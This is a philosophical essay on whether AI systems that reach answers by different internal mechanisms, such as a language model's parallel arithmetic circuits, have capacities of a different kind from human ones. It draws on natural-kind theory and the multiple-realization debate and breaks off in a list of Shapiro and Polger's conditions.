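# Does a different mechanism make AI cognition a different kind of cognition?

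## The question and the ideas it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems add numbers, recall facts, answer questions and solve problems. People describe these abilities with words they first used for one another, such as "remembering", "reasoning" and "understanding". Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these words apply to AI in the same sense. Sceptics often argue that because AI systems get their results in a different way, what they do is different in kind from what humans do, even though people use the same words for both.

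Suppose a teacher asks a schoolchild and a language model (a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text) for the sum of 36 and 59. Both answer 95. The child adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5, one of its models from 2024, does the sum. According to Beckmann and Queloz's (2025) summary in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, several processes run side by side. One estimates the sum at about 92, another determines that the last two digits are 95, and another determines that the last digit is 5. Their contributions add together, and 95 comes out highest. Beckmann and Queloz see some likeness between the digit processes and the way people carry, but the model does not work through the columns in order.

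One possible verdict is that the model has the same capacity to add as the child, and that how it gets to the answer is a separate matter. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a strong version of this view from Cappelen and Dever. On that version, people reliably recognise mental acts such as answering a question, and the same everyday practice leads them to say, literally, that a model answered. A model that answers must then also have the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes.

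A less favourable verdict is that the model has less of the capacity. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that cognition comes in degrees, among people too, so failing one test does not show that an ability is wholly missing. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes a similar judgement about understanding. On Freeborn's account, a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks today's systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their understanding unifies its subject only weakly.

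The remaining verdict is that the model has a different capacity under the same name. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have, and denies that language models have the second kind. Beckmann and Queloz also want finer distinctions, but between varieties of understanding, which is a much milder claim. A strange variety of understanding is still understanding, so some of what psychologists have learned about understanding in people might apply to it. We would have no reason to expect that if the two capacities shared only a name.

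### The inference

With C standing for any capacity, the sceptical argument is short:

1. The model does C by a different mechanism from the human one.
2. Mechanism individuates cognitive kinds: where the mechanism differs, the kind differs.
3. So the model's C is a different kind of thing from human C.

A cognitive kind is a category, such as memory or understanding, whose members share enough for findings about some to hold of others.

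Premise 1 is a claim about how particular systems work. Experiments on memory, arithmetic and uneven ability test it, but whether it is true also depends on which level of description decides whether two processes match. Premise 2 is philosophical. It depends on what makes a category a kind and on whether different mechanisms can produce the same kind, an idea called multiple realization. The debate over whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory is also relevant, as is the question of how closely two functions must match. How we should use the word "understanding" depends on how much of the conclusion is justified.

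The argument has a weakness that is visible before any of that testing. One child might add 36 and 59 by carrying, while another rounds 59 up to 60, adds 36 and takes 1 away. Nobody concludes that the two children are doing different things that happen to share the name "addition". So the premise that different mechanisms make different kinds cannot count every difference. It needs a standard for which differences matter, and the model's mechanism has to differ from the human one *by that standard*. Much of the argument's appeal seems to come from using "different" loosely in premise 1, where a difference is easy to establish, and strictly in premise 2, which needs the stricter sense to be plausible.

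### What is inside a language model

Following the philosophy of science, Millière and Buckner define a mechanism as an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. In a neural network, the phenomenon is the network's behaviour on some task, and the mechanism is usually a "circuit", the part of the network that causes that behaviour. Researchers identify a circuit by altering or disabling a part of the network and checking whether the behaviour changes as they expected.

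A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's numbers with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class". After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, a program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer text. These computations depend on the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over text that often runs to trillions of words, so that the model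 predicts the next token better. During post-training, developers adjust them further so that the model follows instructions and gives answers that people prefer. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and any other information the model uses is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. The leading models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each written token becomes part of the input, so the model can use the text as working space and solve problems that need too many sequential steps for a single pass through the network.

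Evidence for premise 1 has to come from inside trained models. Inferring from this description that the model only predicts tokens, and so cannot really be adding or reasoning, is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimises the model for other things besides prediction, and in any case the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but which produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

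Researchers have found both familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms in language models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified Texas and then used that to reach Austin, as a person might. It handled the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in a less familiar way. Words such as "plays" and "sport" activated a pathway that promoted sports in general, including football, while the name activated another that promoted basketball and suppressed the alternatives. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of memorised fragments, shallow shortcuts and general procedures that work alongside each other with little coordination. They grant that people also rely on shortcuts and parallel processes, but say that people, by contrast, can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that cover many cases.

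So the premise that the model uses a different mechanism is true for some tasks and doubtful for others, and it depends on how much detail one counts. These circuits also come from 2024 models, which are far behind those of late 2026, so they show what such networks can contain but are weaker evidence about the strongest current ones. A model that writes out the columns follows the child's procedure in its text, while a quite different internal process may produce each digit. Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of the mechanism. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is right.

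### Functional role and functionalism

A state's functional role consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Functionalists hold that this role alone makes something a mental state of a given type. *Functionalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the pain, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres may play that role. If a silicon-based state plays it in a Martian, then on this view the Martian is in pain too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) treats memory the same way. If the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function counts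 as a memory, much as anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap.

The best-known rival to functionalism is the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is identical to a type of neural state. It seems to follow that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our beliefs or sensations, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. Someone who accepts the identity theory needs no further argument for a very strong form of premise 2, which functionalists reject.

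Functionalists need not conclude, though, that AI cognition is the same kind as human cognition, because a functional role includes relations among inner states as well as questions and answers. Functionalists broke with the behaviourists, who tried to define mental states by behaviour alone, because a mental state leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other states. Someone who wants coffee, for example, will order it only if they have no stronger desire to avoid it. Two systems can therefore give the same answers but differ in functional role, and a difference in mechanism may produce such a difference. Functionalists disagree about how fine-grained the match between roles has to be.

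Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe a case that makes premise 2 attractive. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time, ignoring air friction. On one test LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%. A scientist who thinks performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A scientist who thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding can prefer EQUATION, because its internal workings capture how distance depends on time.

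Most readers will probably side with EQUATION, but this intuition may show only that mechanism matters because of what it lets one predict. EQUATION can answer questions about a time that is missing from the table, and LOOK-UP can't. Someone who judges by ability alone, including ability on new cases, would therefore also side with EQUATION, without knowing how either system works. To show that mechanism matters in its own right, a defender of premise 2 would need two systems that have the same abilities, including on new cases, but whose internal workings still make them different kinds of thing.

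### How the dispute stalls

Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, found the same pattern in arguments over the minds of animals and of machines. Someone observes a success that suggests a nonhuman has capacity C. Sceptics point out an actual or possible difference between the nonhuman's capacity and the human one, and conclude that the nonhuman lacks C. Optimists accept the difference but reply that the sceptics define C too narrowly, and that the nonhuman has C on another definition. The debate then makes no progress, because neither side can say in a principled way what would settle it or whether anything substantive depends on the answer.

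Boyle's machine example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played Move 37, which commentators agreed no human player would have made and which later proved key to its control of the board. Many people called the move creative, but sceptics answered that it took no more creative insight than AlphaGo's routine moves. The philosopher Marta Halina found support for both views in how the program works. AlphaGo searches through a tree of possible continuations, which resembles the mental simulation that people use in creative problem solving. But it has no information about anything beyond the standard game, and it fails at even minor variants of Go. The two sides could agree on all the facts about the program and still disagree about what creativity requires. If it requires a general understanding of the world, AlphaGo isn't creative; if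 someone can be creative within a single domain, AlphaGo may be.

The numbered inference spells out the sceptics' argument in this exchange. They cite a difference but leave out premise 2, the assumption that would make the difference matter. With AlphaGo, they could also make the easier complaint that the program could do only one thing. That complaint is much weaker now. Language models reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the strongest models of late 2026 prove conjectures that had been open for decades and finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Often nobody doubts the success, so the dispute is about what kind of success it is, and mechanism matters more than it used to.

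Boyle recommends that anyone inclined to dismiss the dispute as verbal first ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. Boyle expects that they often will. Some comparative psychologists prefer to stop asking about capacities and list which mechanisms the human and the nonhuman share. Boyle doubts that this avoids the problem, because a researcher needs some account of what a capacity is before breaking it into component mechanisms. Whether two mechanisms are the same is also as open to dispute as whether two capacities are, since one can describe a mechanism in neural detail or in the more abstract terms of information processing, and the answer may change with the description.

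Boyle proposes instead to read "does it have C?" as asking whether the human and nonhuman capacities belong to one kind *for a given field of inquiry*. A researcher studying disorders of human empathy and one studying how empathy evolved could then classify rats differently, and both could be right. On that reading, premise 2 cannot be a general truth about minds. It might hold in one field and fail in another, depending on what the category is for.

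## What makes a category a kind

A category is projectible when what we learn about some of its members gives us reason to expect the same of the rest. Gold is a kind, and a chemist who finds that one pure sample melts at about 1,337 kelvin can expect the next to melt at the same temperature. The same goes for density, hardness and conductivity. The things on Boyle's desk are not a kind, and someone who finds that one of them is edible has learned nothing about the thing beside it. If Boyle is right that disputes over machine minds are about kinds, then they depend largely on whether psychologists' findings about a human capacity give us any reason to expect the same of the machine's.

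The term "projectible" goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed in the 1950s that observations alone don't tell us which categories to project. He invented the colour "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements conflict over emeralds first examined after that date. W. V. Quine later connected projectible predicates with natural kinds, the groupings that exist in the world whatever we call them. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, openly leaves Goodman's puzzle unsolved and uses a definition on which a predicate P is projectible relative to a predicate Q if and only if we can legitimately infer "x is Q"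 from "x is P". For example, if a stone is an emerald, we can infer that it is green but not that it is oval.

Projectibility comes in degrees. A category can support inferences that rarely fail, or inferences about many different properties, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Electrons have few properties beyond their charge, mass and spin, but those hold without exception. Tigers share many more properties, but with exceptions, since many things can stop a particular tiger from hunting, for example. Cognitive categories are probably more like tigers than electrons, so a handful of failed predictions would not show that a model's capacity falls outside the human kind. Experiments can test how many of the inferences that hold for the human capacity also hold for the model's.

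To be a kind, a category must also let us infer more about its members than the features we used to pick them out. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of round and green things. These include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. Philosophers call such a grouping a nominal kind, because only the name unites it. According to the same entry, if intelligence is just whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail to measure intelligence, and the construct is empty. Likewise, if "reasoning" meant only a high score on a certain set of problems, a person and a model with the same high score would both be reasoning, and we could infer nothing further about either. So the claim that human and machine reasoning "merely share the word" means that reasoning, taken to include both, is a nominal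 kind.

The fact that AI is artificial does not settle whether its cognition is a different kind of cognition. In "natural kind", "natural" contrasts with "arbitrary", and Boyle points out that a diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond. Khalidi's *Cognitive Kinds* (2023) applies the same reasoning to synthetic chemicals, genetically engineered organisms and AI systems, which scientists study and which are no less real because people made them.

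### What holds the properties together

Philosophers disagree about why some categories are projectible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, essentialists hold that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have. Atomic number 79 looks like the essence of gold. Few categories in biology or psychology have anything comparable. Members of a species usually have a lot in common, but biologists rarely find a property that is both shared by all of them and unique to them.

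Richard Boyd's alternative, from around 1990, is to treat a kind as a homeostatic property cluster. Its members tend to share a set of properties, though no single property has to be present in all of them, and a mechanism explains why the properties occur together. Boyle's example is chickenpox, whose symptoms include an itchy, blistering rash, a raised temperature, aches and loss of appetite. A patient may lack one of these, but they tend to occur together because the varicella zoster virus replicates in the body and triggers an immune response. A doctor who recognises some of the symptoms can therefore predict the rest.

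Khalidi thinks Boyd was right that causes matter to kinds but wrong to require a mechanism that holds a kind's properties in balance, since gold has no such mechanism. Khalidi describes kinds as nodes in causal networks, where a few core properties cause many derivative ones, either directly or through a chain. Gold's core includes a narrow range of mass numbers as well as the atomic number that textbooks treat as its essence, and its colour and melting point arise only when many atoms come together under suitable conditions. Khalidi contrasts gold with an imaginary widget that a factory makes at a billionaire's whim. Every widget has the same mass, length and material because the blueprint specifies them. But these properties don't cause one another or jointly cause anything else, so Khalidi thinks widgets are not a good candidate for a natural kind.

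A shared history unites the members of other kinds. The forelimbs of vertebrates form a kind because they descend from the same ancestral structure, although a bat flies with its forelimbs and a mole digs with them. Ruth Millikan describes a related group, copied kinds, whose members come from one another or from a common model in the same historical environment and usually serve some function. Her examples include dogs, doctors and the 1969 Plymouth Valiant.

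### A shared cluster without a shared mechanism

A person and a program might both choose what to do by running through the likely results of each option. They might also share many other properties, such as choosing better with more time, choosing worse when they look further ahead, and making similar mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings. The person relies heavily on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while the program searches a tree of possibilities and has nothing like a hippocampus. Are both processes instances of one kind, mental simulation?

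On a strict reading of Boyd, human and AI cognition are the same kind only if the same type of mechanism explains both clusters of properties. On this reading, the sceptic is right that different mechanisms make different kinds, and because the mechanisms differ, the program has something else that happens to look similar. But by 1999 Boyd accepted that some clusters hold together without a homeostatic mechanism.

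On Khalidi's account, a kind is identified by its core properties, which cause the other properties in the cluster. If representing and comparing possible futures causes the others in both the person and the program, the two cases belong to the same kind, however each system came to do it. Khalidi explicitly denies that a psychological category has to coincide with a neural mechanism to be valid. But if the person looks ahead badly because memories interfere with one another, while the program does so because its number of options grows too fast, the same symptom has different causes, and the resemblance may be superficial.

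On a historical account, whether something belongs to a kind depends on its descent and has little to do with its mechanism. The tree-searching program does not descend from any creature that simulated the future, so it falls outside the kind. This would be true even if engineers had independently hit on exactly the human mechanism. Bat wings and mole claws work differently but belong together because of their shared descent. Language models are a harder case, because they learn from text that people wrote. Khalidi counts imitation and cultural transmission as ways of copying, so one might argue that some of a model's abilities are copies of ours. But a model learns from the products of human thinking, and copying those need not copy the capacity that made them.

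Slater (2015) takes the most permissive view, arguing in *Natural Kindness* that causal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for a kind, and that the cluster of properties need only be stable, whatever keeps it so. On this view, the person and the program belong to one kind if they go on sharing their properties as circumstances vary. Onishi and Serpico (2021) object in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* that this account is too thin, because scientists rely on beliefs about underlying processes when they decide how far to generalise.

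I think this objection is the best argument for taking mechanism seriously. Ten shared properties are some evidence for an eleventh, but the evidence is much better if the same process produces all of them in both systems.

Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier mislabels it. Some researchers conclude that such systems do not really see, because the errors point to a deep difference in mechanism. The mechanism matters here because it makes the systems behave differently from people in cases nobody had tried before. Jaegwon Kim's argument about jade, one name for two different minerals, raises the same worry about any kind that several mechanisms can produce.

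### When are two mechanisms the same?

The argument so far has assumed that we can tell whether two mechanisms are of the same type. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), argues that facts about the world alone don't determine this. Onishi and Serpico set out the reasoning with examples from psychiatry. Researchers should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they find that two kinds of mechanism underlie it, and lump major and minor depression together if they find one mechanism behind both. The sceptic applies this sensible-sounding rule to AI, but it yields objective categories only if there is an objective way to count types of mechanism.

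One obstacle is that whether two things share a mechanism depends on how abstractly the mechanism is described. When a rat learns its way around a maze, a neuroscientist can say that its hippocampus forms a map, that networks of neurons encode the map, or that certain receptors open and change the connections between cells. An animal with different receptors might share the rat's mechanism on the first description but not on the third. Similarly, the model and the child add 36 and 59 by procedures that differ when described in full, but on a looser description both include a step that determines the last digit separately from the rest.

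It is also hard to say where a mechanism ends. Craver holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, so what counts as a part depends on what we want to explain. When a language model writes out its working as it adds, someone who wants to explain the final answer will probably count the written text as a component of the adding mechanism, while someone who wants to explain how the network produces each digit will treat it as a background condition.

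Grouping cases of disease by original cause can also give different categories from grouping them by present workings. Several routes of HIV infection may lead to the same disease process and symptoms, while in late-stage syphilis one original cause can lead to quite different processes. Which grouping is better depends on whether the aim is to prevent the disease or treat it.

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, find a circularity in how cognitive neuroscientists work. To decide whether two tasks use the same capacity, researchers often check whether the tasks engage the same neural mechanism. But to decide whether the mechanism is the same, they must know which differences are relevant and where the mechanism ends, and that depends on the capacity they are trying to explain. Researchers can improve their categories by repeating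 this process, but mechanisms cannot provide an independent test of those categories.

Craver concludes that kinds depend partly on convention, and that we cannot remove this dependence. Onishi and Serpico argue that Khalidi's account does not avoid it either, and his definition of direct causation shows why. One property directly causes another when changing the first, with everything else fixed, would change the second, *relative to some level of analysis*. Khalidi replies in *Cognitive Kinds* that our interests only select which causal structures we look at and do not alter the structures. That seems right, but it doesn't help the sceptic. If a model shares some of these real structures with us but not others, we can't decide where to draw the line just from the fact that its mechanism is different.

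### Which field is asking?

P. D. Magnus's theory, pragmatic naturalism, which Boyle adopts, defines a natural kind as a category that is indispensable for successful science in a given domain, meaning that no other category would support predictions and explanations there equally well. Gold may have an essence, chickenpox a mechanism and chimpanzees a common ancestry, and all three can be kinds. In *Taxonomy, ontology, and natural kinds*, Magnus (2018) separates the question of what distinguishes a kind from an arbitrary class from the question of what sort of thing realizes it, and thinks that many philosophers confuse the two. The sceptical argument about AI is open to the same criticism, because it uses a fact about what realizes a capacity to answer a question about how to classify it.

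This is why Boyle treats the question of whether a machine has a capacity as relative to a particular field of inquiry. Boyle's main example of how fields can differ is the bears of Alaska's ABC islands, which descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can have fertile offspring with either. They are brown and live as brown bears do. A geneticist, who studies how traits pass through interbreeding populations, has reason to count them as polar bears, while an ecologist, who studies how organisms fit into their surroundings, has reason not to. Both can be right, because the two fields need different categories to make good predictions.

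Boyle thinks the two categories of polar bear are related, and don't merely share a name as the bird and the movement called "duck" do. People first noticed big white bears in the Arctic and presumed that they belonged together for some underlying reason. Boyle calls such a provisional grouping an investigative kind. Geneticists and ecologists then each found a natural kind that explained much of what the original bears had in common. Either would have counted as *the* polar bear kind if it had been the only one. Neither is a subdivision of the other. If some white Arctic bears lost the ability to breed with the rest but kept the same way of life, ecologists would still call them polar bears and geneticists would not.

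When two fields draw the boundaries of one investigative kind differently, their members can disagree without either being wrong. Boyle calls this domain mismatch and thinks it is widespread in research on animal and machine minds. Mental simulation is an example. Psychologists worked out what it is by studying people, so a category that serves them well will probably refer to human mechanisms, such as those in the hippocampus. Neither AlphaGo nor a cuttlefish has a hippocampus. Researchers who ask whether these systems simulate must therefore have a broader category in mind, one that might cover both human and nonhuman cases, since they would already expect the answer to be no if they meant the human one.

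A sceptic who points out that AlphaGo has no hippocampus has shown that it falls outside the narrow category, which the optimist never denied. But the optimist still has to find a broader category that is scientifically useful, and there may not be one. It must include the familiar human cases, or it would be a category of something else, and it must support predictions that narrower categories don't. We know beforehand that any category of polar bears has to account for the white bears of the Arctic, but nobody can specify beforehand which nonhuman cases belong in a category of minds, so Boyle expects some disagreement even among careful researchers.

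Sometimes the human category is the one that needs revising. Psychologists have long looked for insight in animals, meaning suddenly solving a problem after getting stuck, with an "aha!" moment. Critics attributed the animals' successes to ordinary associative learning. But later work suggested that the human "aha!" may be an emotional reaction to a problem becoming easier, and that people may reach it through several different processes. If so, sceptics had been comparing animals with a special human mechanism that may not exist. The same could be true of reasoning, so anyone claiming that an AI model lacks the mechanism behind human reasoning first needs evidence that there is a single such mechanism.

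Boyle advises asking the two sides what they want to find out. If neither has a particular field in mind and they simply want to know whether the machine has C, the question has no determinate answer. If they have different fields in mind, they may both be right. If they have the same field in mind, they have a real disagreement, which experiments or better theories may resolve.

### The worry about human interests

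Laura Franklin-Hall objects that if something is a kind only relative to a field, then which kinds exist depends on which projects people happen to pursue. That would undo the contrast between natural kinds and arbitrary groupings such as the things on a desk, since natural kinds were supposed to exist whether or not anyone cared about them.

Boyle answers that a scientific domain is a collection of objects and phenomena, not a group of researchers or a set of aims. The domain of biology would exist even if nobody studied it, and anyone who tried to explain it would still need the category of cuttlefish. Our interests determine which domains we investigate, and therefore which kinds we discover, but not which categories help explain a given domain. For example, a sceptic who says that a model's memory and ours form no kind *for predicting forgetting* is making a claim that could turn out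 false regardless of what anyone hopes.

The reply deals with the charge that anything goes, but it leaves much to choice. There are a great many collections of phenomena, and Boyle finds out which one a researcher means by asking about the researcher's motives. Brigandt goes further in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, arguing that human aims, including practical, ethical and political ones, help fix the boundaries of a kind. Brigandt would drop the word "natural" because it hides this. On either view, someone has to say what the category is for before a difference in mechanism can count against including the machine.

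Researchers in different fields can also disagree about who should define a category. Khalidi argues that cognitive science is better placed than neuroscience to discover cognitive kinds because it also looks for causes of cognition outside the brain. *Who's In and Who's Out of the Cognitive Kinding Game?* (2023) objects that Khalidi's standards for a good category shape this picture of cognitive science, when the practice of the science was supposed to support the standards. The choice of field matters for AI because neuroscientists' definitions of memory or reasoning would nearly always exclude artificial systems. If the definitions came from a science that also studies animals and machines, a difference in mechanism would exclude artificial systems only when it made the broader category worse for prediction and explanation.

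## When different mechanisms still produce one kind

Most philosophers of mind since the 1970s have thought that many different mechanisms can produce the same cognitive kind, such as pain or memory. They call the physical state or process that produces a mental state in a particular creature its realizer.

Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967 against the identity theory. If pain is a brain state, one physical-chemical state must occur in every animal that is in pain, including mammals, reptiles and molluscs such as octopuses, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Water meets a similar condition, because all water is H2O and nothing else is. Putnam thought pain almost certainly does not, because the brains of these animals differ so much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* quotes his concession that parallel evolution might have produced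 the same physical correlate of pain everywhere, which he called an ambitious hypothesis. Memory may be another case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using the mushroom bodies, a very different structure in the insect brain.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science apart from physics, with money as the main example. According to Gresham's law, people hoard good money when bad money enters circulation. People can pay by handing over strings of wampum, handing over dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all these payments would be what Fodor called "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Physicists would have no use for that list, but economists can still discover laws about payments. Fodor expected psychology to be similar,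 and thought that automata could probably fall under psychological categories even though no neurological description fitted them. If that is right, we should expect members of the same psychological kind to differ in mechanism, as a person and a machine do.

### Kim's jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that different physical mechanisms can realize the same mental state and concluded that mental states make poor scientific kinds. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose geologists examine millions of pieces of jade and find them all green, then learn from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so their observations don't support "jade is green" as they seemed to.

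Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the reasoning with a medical case. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it helped them all. Each of them is also a person with "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the same records would be strong evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, though none of the 50,000 had it. Kim answers the objection that any category can be split this way, as emeralds can be into African and non-African, by arguing that the two groups of emeralds resemble each other in the ways that matter for induction, while jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, do not.

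Kim applies this to pain. Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim assumes, as he thinks functionalists must, that such regularities hold because of what happens in the physical realizers. The wiring of the human brain explains why the pains cause anxiety, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same of a Martian with different wiring. On this view there could be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no general science of pain. By the same argument, there would be no general science of reasoning or memory that covered both people and language models.

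This is a better argument for the sceptic than simply insisting that mechanism matters, because it derives the importance of mechanism from what kinds are for. Colin Klein's 2008 example of brittleness supports it, since little of what materials scientists learn about brittle steel is true of brittle glass.

Fodor replied in 1997, as Block reports it, that the list of things that could be jade is closed, containing only jadeite and nephrite, while the list of possible realizers of pain is open. Block thinks this helps Kim, because an open-ended list seems even less projectible than a closed one. Fodor also replied that sciences such as economics have found stable regularities, although their physical realizers are typically heterogeneous. He admitted to having no idea why. In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009), Loewer finds it immensely implausible that the laws of such sciences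 are something over and above the laws of physics. Loewer sketches a more modest view, on which the laws of physics generate all the regularities and the other sciences describe the ones that stand out to us.

The modest view is enough to answer Kim if the regularities exist. But we can't infer from the success of economics whether reasoning, as a category that covers both people and language models, is more like money or jade.

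### Pressures that keep realizers alike

Block explains why systems with different mechanisms might behave alike. His Disney Principle is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that fits a given description. Teacups talk in Disney films, but anything that can really talk needs more structure than a teacup. There may be very few ways to build a thinker, even if there are many ways to build a simple switch. Within these limits, natural selection, learning and deliberate design all tend to produce similar results. Eyes evolved more than once, and each kind had to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, using one of the few materials transparent enough. Schoolchildren learn fractions from different teachers in different ways and end up with much the same understanding.

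Some findings about one system should therefore carry over to others with different mechanisms. Block's best example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied generalisation. For instance, someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will probably try another that resembles it. Shepard placed stimuli in an abstract space where distance stands for how different they seem. He found that the probability of generalising from one to another falls off roughly exponentially with distance, as *e*^(−*kd*), where *d* is the distance and *k* is a constant. The curve fitted data as different as pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code. Shepard also derived it from simple assumptions about a creature's needs and environment, including that the creature updates probabilities on evidence in a Bayesian way. Block would therefore expect the curve in the next evolved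 animal and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

Other findings depend on peculiarities of the nervous system that produces them. During the Second World War, some American airmen in unpressurised planes felt the pain of old dental work again when their sinuses expanded. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas for hand and cheek are next to each other. We shouldn't expect either effect in a creature with a different nervous system, unless we and the creature inherited the effect from a common ancestor.

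Block concludes that kinds are "relative and graded". Findings about generalisation curves project well across perception in general, while findings about phantom hands project poorly. On this account, Kim is wrong about the first sort of finding and right about the second, and there is no further question of whether perception is really a kind. Even jade is not a total failure as a kind, since its two minerals must share something that makes them look alike.

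It is hard to tell the two sorts of finding apart, because we can easily make up an evolutionary reason for nearly any trait, and often just as easily make up one against it. For example, evolution would seem to favor pain that grabs attention, so that the creature deals with the cause, but Block points out that someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to attend to the bear. Block explains what kind of evidence to look for, but without that evidence we cannot sort the findings on any particular capacity.

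### Does human text exert such a pressure?

Language models do not evolve by natural selection, but they learn, and engineers design them. Their training also differs from any pressure Block discusses, because its target is human output. A model gets better at prediction by matching any regularity in what people write, including their common mistakes. Evolution could give two species good eyes but different visual illusions, while training on people's descriptions of illusions pushes a model to reproduce those illusions too.

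A model can match a human regularity without sharing the process behind it, so this does not necessarily make the pressure towards human-like cognition stronger than anything in nature. For example, a model that has read about amputees can predict that a person will report a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek. The model has learned a fact about people, but has no neighbouring hand and cheek areas of its own. When a model and a person give the same answer, it may be because both face the same problem and there are few ways to solve it, or because the model has learned what people say. Only the first is a case of Block's convergence. Testing problems that the training text does not cover can help distinguish the two, since learned reports should be less useful there.

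Grammar provides some evidence of convergence. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) cites work from 2020 and 2023 showing that the tree-like structures linguists use to describe sentences can be recovered from the internal states of language models. Nobody had programmed these structures in, and they seemed to help cause the models' grammatical behaviour. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, whose command of grammar hardly anyone disputes, but the result is still relevant because it concerns how a model gets grammar right. Perhaps nothing can predict sentences well for long without tracking how their words group together.

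Training on human text puts much less pressure on a model to reproduce features of thought that leave little trace in writing, such as how long a person hesitated, or what they forgot and later looked up. Post-training also rewards correct answers, which pulls a model away from human thinking where people usually go wrong. So training on human text probably is the kind of pressure Block describes, but an uneven one. It gives us more reason to expect shared structure in language than shared limits on memory or attention.

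### What counts as a real case

More recently, critics of multiple realization have questioned how often it happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that philosophers count far too many differences as different realizations. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations of a corkscrew. Neither are a steel one and an aluminium one, because both metals are rigid enough that the difference has no effect on removing corks.

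Shapiro then argued that if two systems do the job through the same properties, they are only one realization. If they rely on different properties, they are probably different kinds, and the laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Ken Aizawa has a good answer, which he calls compensatory differences. A change in one relevant property can cancel out a change in another, leaving the result exactly the same. For example, aluminium conducts less well than copper, but a suitably thicker aluminium wire has the same electrical resistance as a copper wire of equal length. The wires differ in metal and thickness, both of which affect resistance, yet the circuit laws that apply to them are not dull.

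Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned the demand for relevant differences into explicit conditions in 2012. In plain terms, two systems realize one kind in different ways only if:

1. the science that studies the capacity puts them in the same kind;
2. the science that studies the mechanisms puts them in different kinds;
3. the differences between the mechanisms are among the features that give both systems the capacity;
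4. these differences do not simply correspond to differences in the capacity itself.

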